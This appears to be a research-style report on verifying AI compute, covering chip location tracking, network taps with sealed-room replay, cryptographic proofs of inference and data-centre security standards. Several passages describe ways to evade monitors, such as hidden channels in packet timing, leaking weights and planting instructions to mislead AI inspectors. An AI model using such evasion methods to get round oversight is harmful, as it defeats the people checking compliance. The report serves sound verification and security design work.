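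Nvidia's own products are better evidence than one congressman's memory of a private conversation, which is weak support, especially since he wants the bill to pass. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* quoted a Nvidia official who described software that estimates a chip's position from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install it. Nvidia did not give a starting date or explain how it would check locations during government audits.

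TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators, not many more than the 83,000 in the single Meta cluster described earlier. But it is hard to call something "infeasible" when a company now requires it of its own customers. "Untested" is fairer, if it means untested against owners who are trying to cheat. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on the H100. It complains that trade associations want proof at "global deployment scale" while opposing the deployment that would provide it. That complaint is justified as far as the software's reliability is concerned, but a large roll-out among honest customers would not show how well the software stands up to smugglers.

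The Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that signals were also the cheapest of the three options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

Congress is attaching the Act to the annual defence bill. The Senate's version already included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The version the House had passed contained nothing comparable. Support grew during a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that is under investigation for suspected smuggling and denies wrongdoing. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put the Act into the joint text, according to the journalist Eastland. Her sources said the Act had changed only minimally. The text was not yet public, and Congress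 still had to pass the whole package, as it has every year for half a century.

The Act would require a way to locate chips but not a way to switch them off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence and verify it before connecting. These licences would resemble those in the FlexHEG design, except that one government would issue them.

### What opponents say, and how good the answers are

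Any mechanism that lets outsiders query or control a chip gives attackers a new target. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, has argued that there is no such thing as a good secret back door, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*. China's internet regulator has questioned the company about back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia has a good answer to these concerns for its location software. The program is open source, customers install it themselves, and it cannot disable a chip or change what it does, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

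That answer doesn't work for a FlexHEG, because its purpose is to stop the chip. Published designs and shared signatures reduce the risk that one party misuses it, but accidents could still happen. If one self-destructing case in a thousand went off by mistake each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them annually, or about $3 million at $30,000 each. A hostile state that found a way to trigger the mechanism remotely could destroy every chip in the cluster. For this reason too, a case that only records tampering seems the better place to start.

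Foreign customers may also buy elsewhere if American chips report on them. When news of Nvidia's software came out, analysts already doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the H200. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* responds that governments could reward makers of verifiable chips by letting them sell in more allied and neutral markets. This should work while buyers in those markets have few alternatives to Nvidia, but less well if Chinese accelerators catch up.

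Whether a smuggler tampers with chips depends partly on the cost. Ten thousand smuggled accelerators are worth about $300 million. If extracting a key costs $1,000 per chip, the smuggler pays $10 million, which adds about 3% to his expenses. At $30,000 per chip, his expenses would double. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* relies on this reasoning when it concedes that software checks are easier to fool than purpose-built hardware but calls them a strong deterrent for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake thousands of locations. The reasoning fails if someone finds a flaw that exposes the keys of every chip of one model, because the smuggler then pays for the discovery only once.

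Chips already sold are the hardest case for all these schemes. The committee's text applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it would not cover a chip already in its final rack unless the chip moved again. Fleet Intelligence also runs on the H100 generation, but someone who bought smuggled chips has no reason to install it. Nobody can add an integrated FlexHEG to a finished chip, and a retrofit needs access to the building. The problem eases somewhat with time, because a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced work within about four years of its successor's launch, on the estimate that Petrie and Aarne use. Until then, anyone who wants to know what those older chips are doing needs methods that don't rely on the chips themselves.

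## Can a cluster be checked without trusting its chips?

A cluster can in principle be checked without trusting its chips if inspectors monitor the cables instead. Devices on the cables fingerprint the traffic, and the operator keeps the traffic itself. The inspectors later choose fingerprints at random and check whether the declared work reproduces them. This would also work for accelerators already in use. Researchers have tested some parts of the scheme, but nobody has built all of it. Instead of trusting each other's chips, both sides would depend heavily on guards, sealed rooms and inspections of the building.

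### Why rivals may trust no common chip

Neither government would rely on the other's chip makers for attestation, so the two could try to design a neutral chip together and publish every detail. They would then have to show that the factory made exactly that chip, which is much harder.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes research showing that a saboteur could hide a fault in a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how the silicon conducts. The sabotage adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust to examine nuclear warheads. According to Cankaya, they succeeded only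 with extremely simple circuits, whereas an H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors.

Cankaya recommends that each side trust only its own machines, instead of relying on processors that both sides trust, and that both watch what passes between them. The shared parts would be simple optical ones, such as a fibre splitter, which can be two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. The splitter contains no logic to sabotage, and either side can put it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory without warning.

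### From the cable to a sealed room

The MIRI paper is a working draft that asks experts to point out its mistakes. It assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government secretly working with all its companies to break the agreement, and the verifier is a rival government that wants to steal the prover's models. Cankaya wants a system that can go into existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

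Suppose an American company runs the cluster, Chinese inspectors check it, and a user asks a model to summarise a contract. The request enters a pod, a group of a few hundred accelerators connected to the outside only by monitored cables. A network tap on the cable copies the passing traffic, hashes it in batches of packets, and sends the inspectors only the hashes. The tap has fixed circuits and no software, and it doesn't distinguish a contract from a software update.

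The company may suspect the Chinese-made tap of sending more than the hashes. A splitter gives the company a copy of everything the tap sends, so the company can compare it with hashes recalculated from its own record of the traffic. The light could still carry a hidden message, for example in its timing. To prevent this, the company's own device receives the hashes and sends them on at its own pace. A second splitter lets the inspectors confirm that this device has changed nothing.

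The company stores the readable traffic and writes a manifest listing the job that each group of hashes belongs to. To test whether the manifest is accurate, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, perhaps weeks later, and send their choice through a data diode into a sealed room inside the company's data centre. The company must then supply the traffic that produced those hashes and the technical details needed to repeat the work.

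The room contains at least three small clusters, built from different hardware and software. The company trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster hashes the traffic to confirm that the company hasn't altered it. It then runs the request again with the declared model and compares the answers. Finally, it checks the job against the agreement, for example by looking up the model on a list of approved ones. The clusters compare their results, and a message leaves the room only if the results match. If every check passes, the message might contain only the hashes they checked. The inspectors never see the contract or the weights.

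Rerunning a large model takes fast accelerators, which might be compromised. Each side therefore puts a small controller it trusts in charge of the untrusted accelerators. The controller sends the accelerator the request but not the answer the company claimed, so the accelerator can't copy that answer and has to do the calculation to match it.

If the company can't supply data that match a hash, it fails the check. A rerun with a different result is harder to interpret, because the company may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree with one another, no verdict is released and an investigation begins. Inspectors can learn something even from a missing verdict, so a compromised machine could deliberately cause disagreements to leak information one bit at a time. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many such disagreements to tolerate.

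Several parts of the scheme have precedents. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to tap and timestamp its trading network. For warhead inspections, researchers built a system called CIVET that analyses secret radiation measurements and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. Those inspectors needed to answer one yes-or-no question about an object, whereas a data centre would need checks on millions of different jobs a day.

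The scheme suits inference better than training. During inference, the heaviest traffic stays inside each pod, and the tapped cable carries mostly text and files. In a large training run, gradients travel between pods, so inspectors would have to either treat the entire cluster as one unit or tap the much faster back-end network. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing whether simple splitters work at those speeds.

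A hidden job might also send nothing out for weeks. As an optional extra check, the inspectors could fill a machine's memory with random data and demand randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. A machine that had kept a secret model in memory would lack room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its disks would take hours. Such a machine might still pass by fetching the missing pieces from a neighbour. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a timer on the network can detect whether a piece came from the machine's own memory or the neighbour's.

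### One gateway for the whole building

The MIRI design builds on the fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues proposed earlier in 2026, in work linked to Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab. They call the device a secure gateway and place it where the data centre connects to the outside world. The two papers share a lead author, so their agreement is not independent support for the idea.

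The gateway also overwrites several numbers in each network packet's header with random ones. The sender can choose the original numbers freely, so a dishonest operator could hide a message in them. Neither side would let the other pick the replacements, so each side's device commits to a secret number before either reveals its own. The gateway then combines the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each must choose before seeing the other's number. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals less.

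A single token would be easy to guess from its fingerprint, because a model's vocabulary contains only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one Bitcoin-mining chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They therefore suggest hashing at least ten tokens at a time.

The hard drives needed to keep a year of traffic from 100,000 accelerators would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size. At 2,000 tokens a second each, the accelerators produce 200 million tokens a second. If every token is sent in its own 200-byte wrapper, the traffic is 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. This estimate is pessimistic, because wrapping several tokens together and compressing the data would save most of the space.

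A gateway at the cluster's outside link needs far fewer devices than taps on every pod, so there is less equipment to guard. But it does not monitor activity inside the cluster. Taps on each pod can link a job to particular machines and hours, which is better evidence for a claim such as "this cluster ran only inference".

Nobody has built the gateway yet. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have cleaned packet headers at full speed with specialised hardware, so the gap looks like an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

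### How many checks are enough?

In most computer security, the attacker has the advantage. A thief can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. A state that secretly breaks an agreement is in the opposite position, because a single failed attempt can expose it. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call such a party a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. If *P* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain, a covert adversary has no reason to cheat when

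*P* × *C* > *G*.

If the penalty for getting caught is ten times the gain from cheating, a detection chance of just over 10% is enough to deter it. Inspectors therefore don't have to examine everything, and they can use the formula for random challenges to calculate how much to examine.

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false. A record picked at random is honest with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent picks are all honest with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

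*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance that every pick is honest is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the inspectors catch the cheat with about 95% probability. The table gives results for other values.

| Checks | Chance of catching a 1% violation rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
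| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Solving the formula for *n* shows that a 95% chance of detection takes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) checks, or about 3/*p* when the violation rate *p* is small. If the rate is ten times lower, the same chance of detection takes about ten times as many checks.

The chance of detection doesn't depend on the total amount of traffic. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 accelerators that answers 17 billion requests a day. Three thousand checks would cover only about one request in 5.7 million but would still catch a 0.1% violation rate with 95% probability. Detection also becomes more likely over time. With 300 checks a month, a state that cheats at a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of escaping detection each month, but less than a 3% chance of escaping it for a year.

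The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If reruns detect only half of the false records they check, inspectors need twice as many checks. The formula also covers only cables that have taps, so it doesn't help with undeclared sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect such sites to become impossible to find as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

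A more serious limit is that the formula treats violations as a percentage of traffic, while harm often depends on their absolute number. In Cankaya's fleet, 0.1% of the traffic is 17 million requests a day. A state that needs millions of model answers to train a secret model would run a real risk of detection, but a laboratory that asks an approved model a thousand questions about a weapon would almost certainly escape. Cankaya describes using approved models for forbidden purposes as the hardest violation to detect, and random sampling is weakest when that use is rare.

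Deterrence also works only if the cheater fears the penalty. If a government believes that a secret lead in AI would settle a war in its favour, *G* may exceed any penalty that other states could impose. The government could also leave the agreement openly, and the taps would then give the others early warning at best. And a state can practise its attack on a copy of the monitoring equipment, so it might know its odds better than the inspectors do.

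### When a rerun gives a different answer

A problem with replay is that an honest operator's original answer and the inspectors' rerun may differ in their last digits, because computers round numbers as they add them.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 4 and 4 to 1,000. If it adds one 4 at a time, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 both times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Accelerators keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. A tiny difference in the result can change which token a model outputs, and then every later token may change too.

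Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested how random these differences are. The experiments used two common programs for running language models, on Nvidia accelerators rented from two cloud companies. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long, and the models included versions of Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM in several number formats. Repeated runs almost always gave results identical to the last bit when the accelerator type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. Two A100s from different cloud companies also gave identical results.

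The exceptions were some models with weights stored as integers. Cankaya traced the problem to code in which parallel processes add to the same total in whatever order they finish. With Qwen 3 8B, switching to another version of that code made the results repeatable.

Batch size, the number of requests an accelerator processes together, is the only one of these conditions that changes from moment to moment. The number of other requests in the batch often affected the result, but their contents never did. Operators would therefore have to record one extra number, the batch size, for each pass through the model.

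*Signed but Steerable* (2026) found a similar pattern in software that turns text into vectors for search. Repeated runs gave identical results, but batch size changed the results by about one part in ten million in one number format and one in ten thousand in another. One method of compressing numbers to integers gave differences of up to 0.03, depending on what else was in the batch.

The inspectors don't need the same accelerators. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia accelerators, the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. Most of the tests covered separate parts of the language model Qwen 3 4B, but one covered a complete pass through all 36 layers. Its results matched the accelerators' bit for bit. The program has not been optimised for speed, and a 4-billion-parameter model is much smaller than the largest in use, so this is a proof of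 concept.

Another approach tolerates small differences. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider declares its model, number format, sampling settings and the starting value of its random number generator. The verifier runs the declared model over the same request and answer, measures how far the answer departs from that model's predictions, and decides whether ordinary rounding could explain the gap. This is efficient because the verifier can process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token. According to Cankaya, the method can detect a provider that secretly compresses the model or makes any other change that disturbs the numbers at least as much.

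*TOPLOC* uses short fingerprints of the model's intermediate results, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its own tests across several types of hardware, it detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms. These results are excellent for a customer checking whether a cheap provider has swapped the model.

A rival state needs more than a check with some tolerance, because any tolerance leaves room for a hidden message. An operator could send information by choosing among several answers that all pass the check. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even the best tolerant check lets through about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens a second each would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in under three days. This estimate assumes that the operator controls every answer and runs the cluster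 at full capacity. Even so, the possible leak is a good reason for a treaty to require exact replay, despite the extra records needed.

### Proof instead of a sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary. The company would prove mathematically that a committed model gave a certain answer, and the inspectors would check the proof without handling the weights. Cankaya treats this as a second plan in case the amount of computation the proofs require falls far enough.

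It may seem strange that anyone can check a huge calculation without repeating it. Multiplying two tables of numbers, which makes up most of a model's work, shows how. Suppose the prover multiplies

*A* = (1 2; 3 4) and *B* = (5 6; 7 8)

and claims that the result is *C* = (19 22; 43 51), where the semicolons separate the rows. The last number should be 50. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 10, and treats them as a column *r*. Multiplying *B* by *r* gives 75 and 101, and multiplying *A* by those gives 277 and 629. If *C* were correct, *C* times *r* would give the same pair, but it gives 277 and 639.

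Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns each takes a trillion small multiplications, while this check takes about 300 million. A false result passes only if the random numbers happen to cancel out the error, which is very unlikely when they come from a large range. Real proof systems apply related checks to values that the prover has committed to and keeps hidden. The prover must commit before it learns the random numbers, because otherwise it could choose a false result that passes the check.

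The prover still has a lot of work to do. Cankaya bases his cost estimates on zkLLM, a system from 2024 that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 300 proofs take

300 × 803 / 3,600 ≈ 67 GPU-hours,

and 3,000 proofs take about 670. That is already affordable for the owner of a large cluster. Cankaya calculates that 100 accelerators, a twentieth of one percent of his imaginary fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. A day without a failure would then rule out a violation rate above 0.028% with 95% confidence.

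Proofs have since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) took 92.5 seconds on one accelerator to prove that the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B had produced a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Per parameter and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though on newer hardware. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that publishing about 20,000 of them would leak a company's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

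In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which hides the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

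| System | Model and length | Time per proof on one accelerator | 300 proofs | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | 67 GPU-hours | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 7.7 GPU-hours | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion in use, 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average | 0.8 GPU-hours | Yes |

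The rows are not directly comparable, because the models, lengths and accelerators all differ. But at FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could produce the 3,000 proofs needed to detect a 0.1% violation rate in about eight hours. Random sampling makes the method practical, because FlashProve takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much accelerator time as ordinary processing of the same text. Proving every answer continuously would need a proving cluster many times the size of the original.

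Speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle for requests of this length. A bigger one is that these systems prove calculations with whole numbers, while commercial clusters use rounded decimals. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test of 192 replies produced in the ordinary way, none of which matched the first choices of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. An honest company could fail such a check every time unless it served customers the whole-number version.

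Using whole-number versions of models would reduce quality somewhat. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first as the original 86.3% of the time. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals. Many customers might accept this loss, but a company competing closely with rivals might not.

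Another solution would be to prove the rounding steps themselves, which Cankaya regards as an open problem. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to have proved answers from unmodified commercial software. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its main result took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Others will have to reproduce the result before anyone can plan a treaty around it.

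Anthropic acknowledges that FlashProve has other limits. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it accepts only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than a long conversation contains. It hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture, which a company may also want to keep secret. The time it takes to generate a proof might also leak information about the weights.

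Faster checks exist for settings where secrecy matters less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals a few paths through the network. Preparing the commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. But each check reveals some of the weights, which a rival state could collect.

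Methods for checking training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) can produce a certificate about a finished model in 41 to 59 seconds, however long the training took, because it proves a single pass through the model instead of the training steps. The certificate can't show how much computing power the developer used or whether it ran other training jobs, which are the things a limit on training is meant to control.

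### What the scheme leaves to guards and judges

Data can also get past the taps as radio waves, sound or changes in the power supply. Cankaya considers blocking such signals completely unrealistic and suggests using shielding, filters and deliberate noise to keep them below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a three-kilobyte answer would take 24 seconds. The defence would therefore protect weights well but do much less to stop an operator from secretly using a model to answer a few important questions.

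The sealed room needs stricter protection because the inspectors' own programmable machines handle the company's weights there. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. The room is small, perhaps three racks of servers, so strict protection is more practical there than across an entire data centre.

False alarms are a less obvious danger. The sampling formula works against honest operators in the same way as it works against cheats. Suppose one honest record in 10,000 fails its rerun because of a software bug or a faulty memory chip. With 3,000 checks a day, the chance of at least one false alarm is

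1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3,000 ≈ 26%,

which means about 110 failed records a year. If inspectors treated each one as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. If they got used to dismissing them, a cheat could hide behind the same excuse. Cankaya mentions the mistaken intelligence about weapons in Iraq as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence. He wants both sides to test the system for typical faults first, and to agree on a series of further disclosures that would settle whether a failure was an accident. He leaves the details open, and they may be as difficult to negotiate as the limits on AI themselves.

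Replay can establish which model produced an answer, but not why someone requested it. The same question about a virus might come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. Cankaya would let AI models inspect the text inside the sealed room, and researchers have begun to test such inspectors. An operator might insert instructions that mislead them. Inspectors may also make it harder to meet the rule that all the clusters must agree. Two exact reruns should give the same numbers, but two different AI inspectors could disagree about the purpose of a request even if neither has been misled. If both sides used the same inspector to avoid this, one trick could mislead every copy.

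Everything else depends on people and physical security. Someone has to confirm that each cable has a tap, that nobody has swapped a tap for a copy, and that no technician has carried out a disk. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre and of the devices they touch, along with surprise inspections of the optical parts. He has not yet worked out how to install the taps securely or power them without opening another channel. Guards can take bribes, so he suggests mixed teams whose members watch one another. A government that refuses to let foreign inspectors near its data centres could not use this system, even if the taps and the mathematics improved.

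## What do standards, inspections and audits add?

Even good monitoring devices depend on people who can enter the building, look for undeclared cables, and report to someone with the power to act. Institutions set agreed requirements, grant a right of entry, vet staff and suppliers, and impose consequences for failure, none of which devices can do. For AI clusters, most of these arrangements are still new or missing. The dedicated standards are recent and mostly drafts, and inspectors have no reliable way to find a hidden cluster of fewer than about 10,000 accelerators.

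### A shared list of requirements

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used security standards with the needs of clusters that train leading models, and concludes that none of the standards was designed for this purpose. They rely on a firewall to inspect important traffic as it crosses the edge of the data centre, but the heaviest traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators, too fast for the usual inspection tools. The standards also don't cover checkpoints well enough, although each one is a portable copy of the model. Developers therefore treat the cluster as an ordinary data centre or improvise their own rules, so auditors have no consistent basis for comparing developers.

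The Foundation recommends writing overlays, which take an existing catalogue of security controls and add only what a special setting needs. The usual starting point is SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay of this kind. It assumes an attacker with about 1,000 skilled people, up to $1 billion and several years. The task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to put SL5 protection in place by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Shielded buildings and new chip security features take more than six months, so the first version covers only measures that take years to arrange. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably arrive too late on the current path, after AI systems can automate AI research.

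| Document | Author | Status | Scope | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard | Task force within a non-profit, with staff from AI companies | Preliminary draft 0.1, March 2026 | Buildings, staff, suppliers, chips and networks, but only the slow-to-build parts | The company's own security chief or site security manager accredits the building |
| SP 800-239 | NIST | Voluntary public draft, July 2026 | The computing environment only | Logs and audit trails, with continuous compliance checks |
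| TS 104 033 | ETSI, a European standards body | Published specification | Platforms that host AI applications | Protected logs and a verifiable record of each model's development |

Guo and Tomlinson wrote the NIST draft, and the comment period closed on 25 September. It analyses threats and makes basic recommendations, but leaves the building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a separate initiative. An operator could therefore follow the whole draft and still fail to stop a bribed technician from carrying out a disk.

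Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes the European specification, which bans remote access to accounts with full control of the machine and requires support for secure boot. Platforms should also isolate customers who share an accelerator from one another, and detect attempts to extract secrets from a model by querying it. These are mostly properties of the platform's hardware and software, so attestation could support some of them.

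The programme of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on two more forthcoming texts. Jair Aguirre's is on RAND's SL3 standard, and Tomlinson's is on a security framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A standard for SL3 could be useful sooner than one for SL5, because Thiergart guesses that most leading developers were still working towards SL3 in 2025.

Higher levels also conflict with the way companies now train models. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre to train a single model. The SL5 draft requires each weight enclave (the isolated network that holds the weights) to stay inside one building, and it forbids direct network links between enclaves. It acknowledges that this may make training across several sites infeasible. A speculative workaround is to carry each day's gradients between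 sites on encrypted drives.

### Staff, suppliers and consequences

The SL5 draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity. For the top two levels, the company interviews candidates and their referees. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The draft calls this the closest a private company can get to a government security clearance. It leaves open whether that is enough against a foreign intelligence service.

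For suppliers, the draft requires an inventory ranked by importance, and inspection of critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards. Inspectors would use X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These can expose a counterfeit part or an added component, but would probably miss the dopant sabotage that Cankaya describes.

A standard has consequences only if someone attaches them. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026, republished by Mondaq) that NIST's publications are voluntary for private companies, but federal purchasing rules now require contractors to implement SP 800-53. The new draft could become a requirement for contractors in the same way. IAPS adds that governments could make a data-centre standard a condition for exporting chips, and that companies could use it to show insurers and customers how secure they are.

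RAND outlines four ways to organise compliance:

- a government enforces standards on high-risk developers;
- a government programme approves developers for federal use;
- an industry consortium certifies companies that comply;
- companies regulate themselves, with government help on standards and intelligence.

Security standards differ mainly in what a company loses if it fails to meet them. If the standard is a legal requirement, the company breaks the law. If it is a condition of selling to the federal government, the company loses federal customers. If it is a voluntary certification, the company loses a certificate, which matters only if buyers ask for one. Under self-regulation, the company risks little beyond embarrassment, and outsiders may never learn of the failure because companies don't publish their security levels.

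### One requirement, from text to test

NIST's control SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of information, and to run exfiltration tests as often as it decides. The SL5 draft adds that hardware must cap the rate at which data leaves a weight enclave. It doesn't specify a rate, so each developer sets the cap based on its model's size and its threat model.

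An auditor should therefore begin with the number. If the smallest useful copy of the weights has *S* bits, and stealing it should take at least *T* seconds, the cap is

*r* = *S* / *T*.

Suppose the weights take up a terabyte at 16 bits each. A thief could round them to 4 bits and still have a usable model, so *S* is 250 gigabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bits. The attacker in the draft can work for years. If *T* is two years, about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, the cap is roughly 32,000 bits a second. At one megabit a second, the thief could extract the rounded copy in 23 days.

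A cap of 32 kilobits a second lets through 4,000 bytes, about one long answer, every second. That is too little for a public chatbot, but it might suit a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the draft's primary use case. The draft suggests sending out only the final answers and keeping the model's reasoning inside. If a developer trusts its monitoring to stop a leak within a month, it can justify a much higher cap, but then the auditor has to test the monitoring too.

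The next step is to turn the requirement into a yes-or-no question. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, does this with procedures that begin "Determine if". For the parent control, SC-7, the assessor determines if the parts of the network that the public can reach are separate from the internal ones. The SL5 draft has no such procedure for its cap, so the auditor would have to write one, such as "Determine if all routes out of the enclave together carry no more than 32 kilobits a second."

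| Evidence | What it supports | How a dishonest operator could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation of the cap and the wiring plan | The design fits the threat model | Leave a cable off the plan |
| The auditor's own trace of every cable, including the management network | The room matches the plan | Add a cable after the visit |
| The limiter's settings and the rule that two people must approve changes | No single employee can raise the cap | Order both people to approve |
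| A test in which the auditor pushes random data down every route and measures it outside | No more than 14.4 megabytes an hour gets out | Replace the limiter later |
| A year of daily traffic totals, at most 346 megabytes each | The cap held between visits | Falsify the totals |

Standards, inspections and audits provide good evidence for a hospital or an insurer that trusts the operator's motives. A rival state would also want to put its own seal on the limiter and its own tap on the cable.

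The auditor should examine the encrypted drives as well as the limiter, because the draft lets larger transfers leave on them and one drive can hold the entire model. The auditor should pick serial numbers at random from the drive register and ask to see each drive, or proof of where it went. Two people, at least one of them at the highest clearance level, have to authorise any operation on the weights, so the auditor can also ask each of them separately what was on the drive.

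The draft lets the company decide how often to run exfiltration tests. Suppose it tests every three months, and each test has a chance *q* of getting data out. The probability that four independent tests all fail to get data out is (1 − *q*)⁴, which is below 5% only if *q* is above 53%. A year without a successful exfiltration is therefore weak evidence of security, since a method of theft that works half the time could still fail all four tests. With twenty tests, the 53% threshold would fall to 14%.

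### Certificates, monitors, surprise visits and red teams

One of the rules the SL5 draft borrows from US intelligence facilities requires guards to respond to alarms within five minutes where secret material is kept outside locked containers. There are several ways to check whether they do, and they find different faults.

Certification is a formal judgement that a site meets the standard at a point in time. For example, an assessor reads the guards' contract, watches a drill and issues a certificate. Customers who cannot visit the site can rely on the certificate, but the guards knew about the drill in advance, so it may not show how they would respond without warning. In the SL5 draft, the person who makes this judgement is also an employee of the company.

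With continuous monitoring, software records how long guards take to answer every alarm. It would show a gradual rise in response times, for example from four minutes to seven over a year. Guo and Tomlinson favour this approach, which they call verification-by-design, and want users, operators and exporters to have compliance results in real time. But the software only measures alarms that the operator has connected to it.

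An unannounced inspector can set off an alarm at three in the morning on a public holiday. This test shows how the site responds when nobody has prepared, but only on that night.

A red team might set off twenty false alarms until the guards stop hurrying, and then break in. Red teaming is useful because it can expose a weakness that no requirement mentions. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, for the same reason that four clean exfiltration tests are weak evidence.

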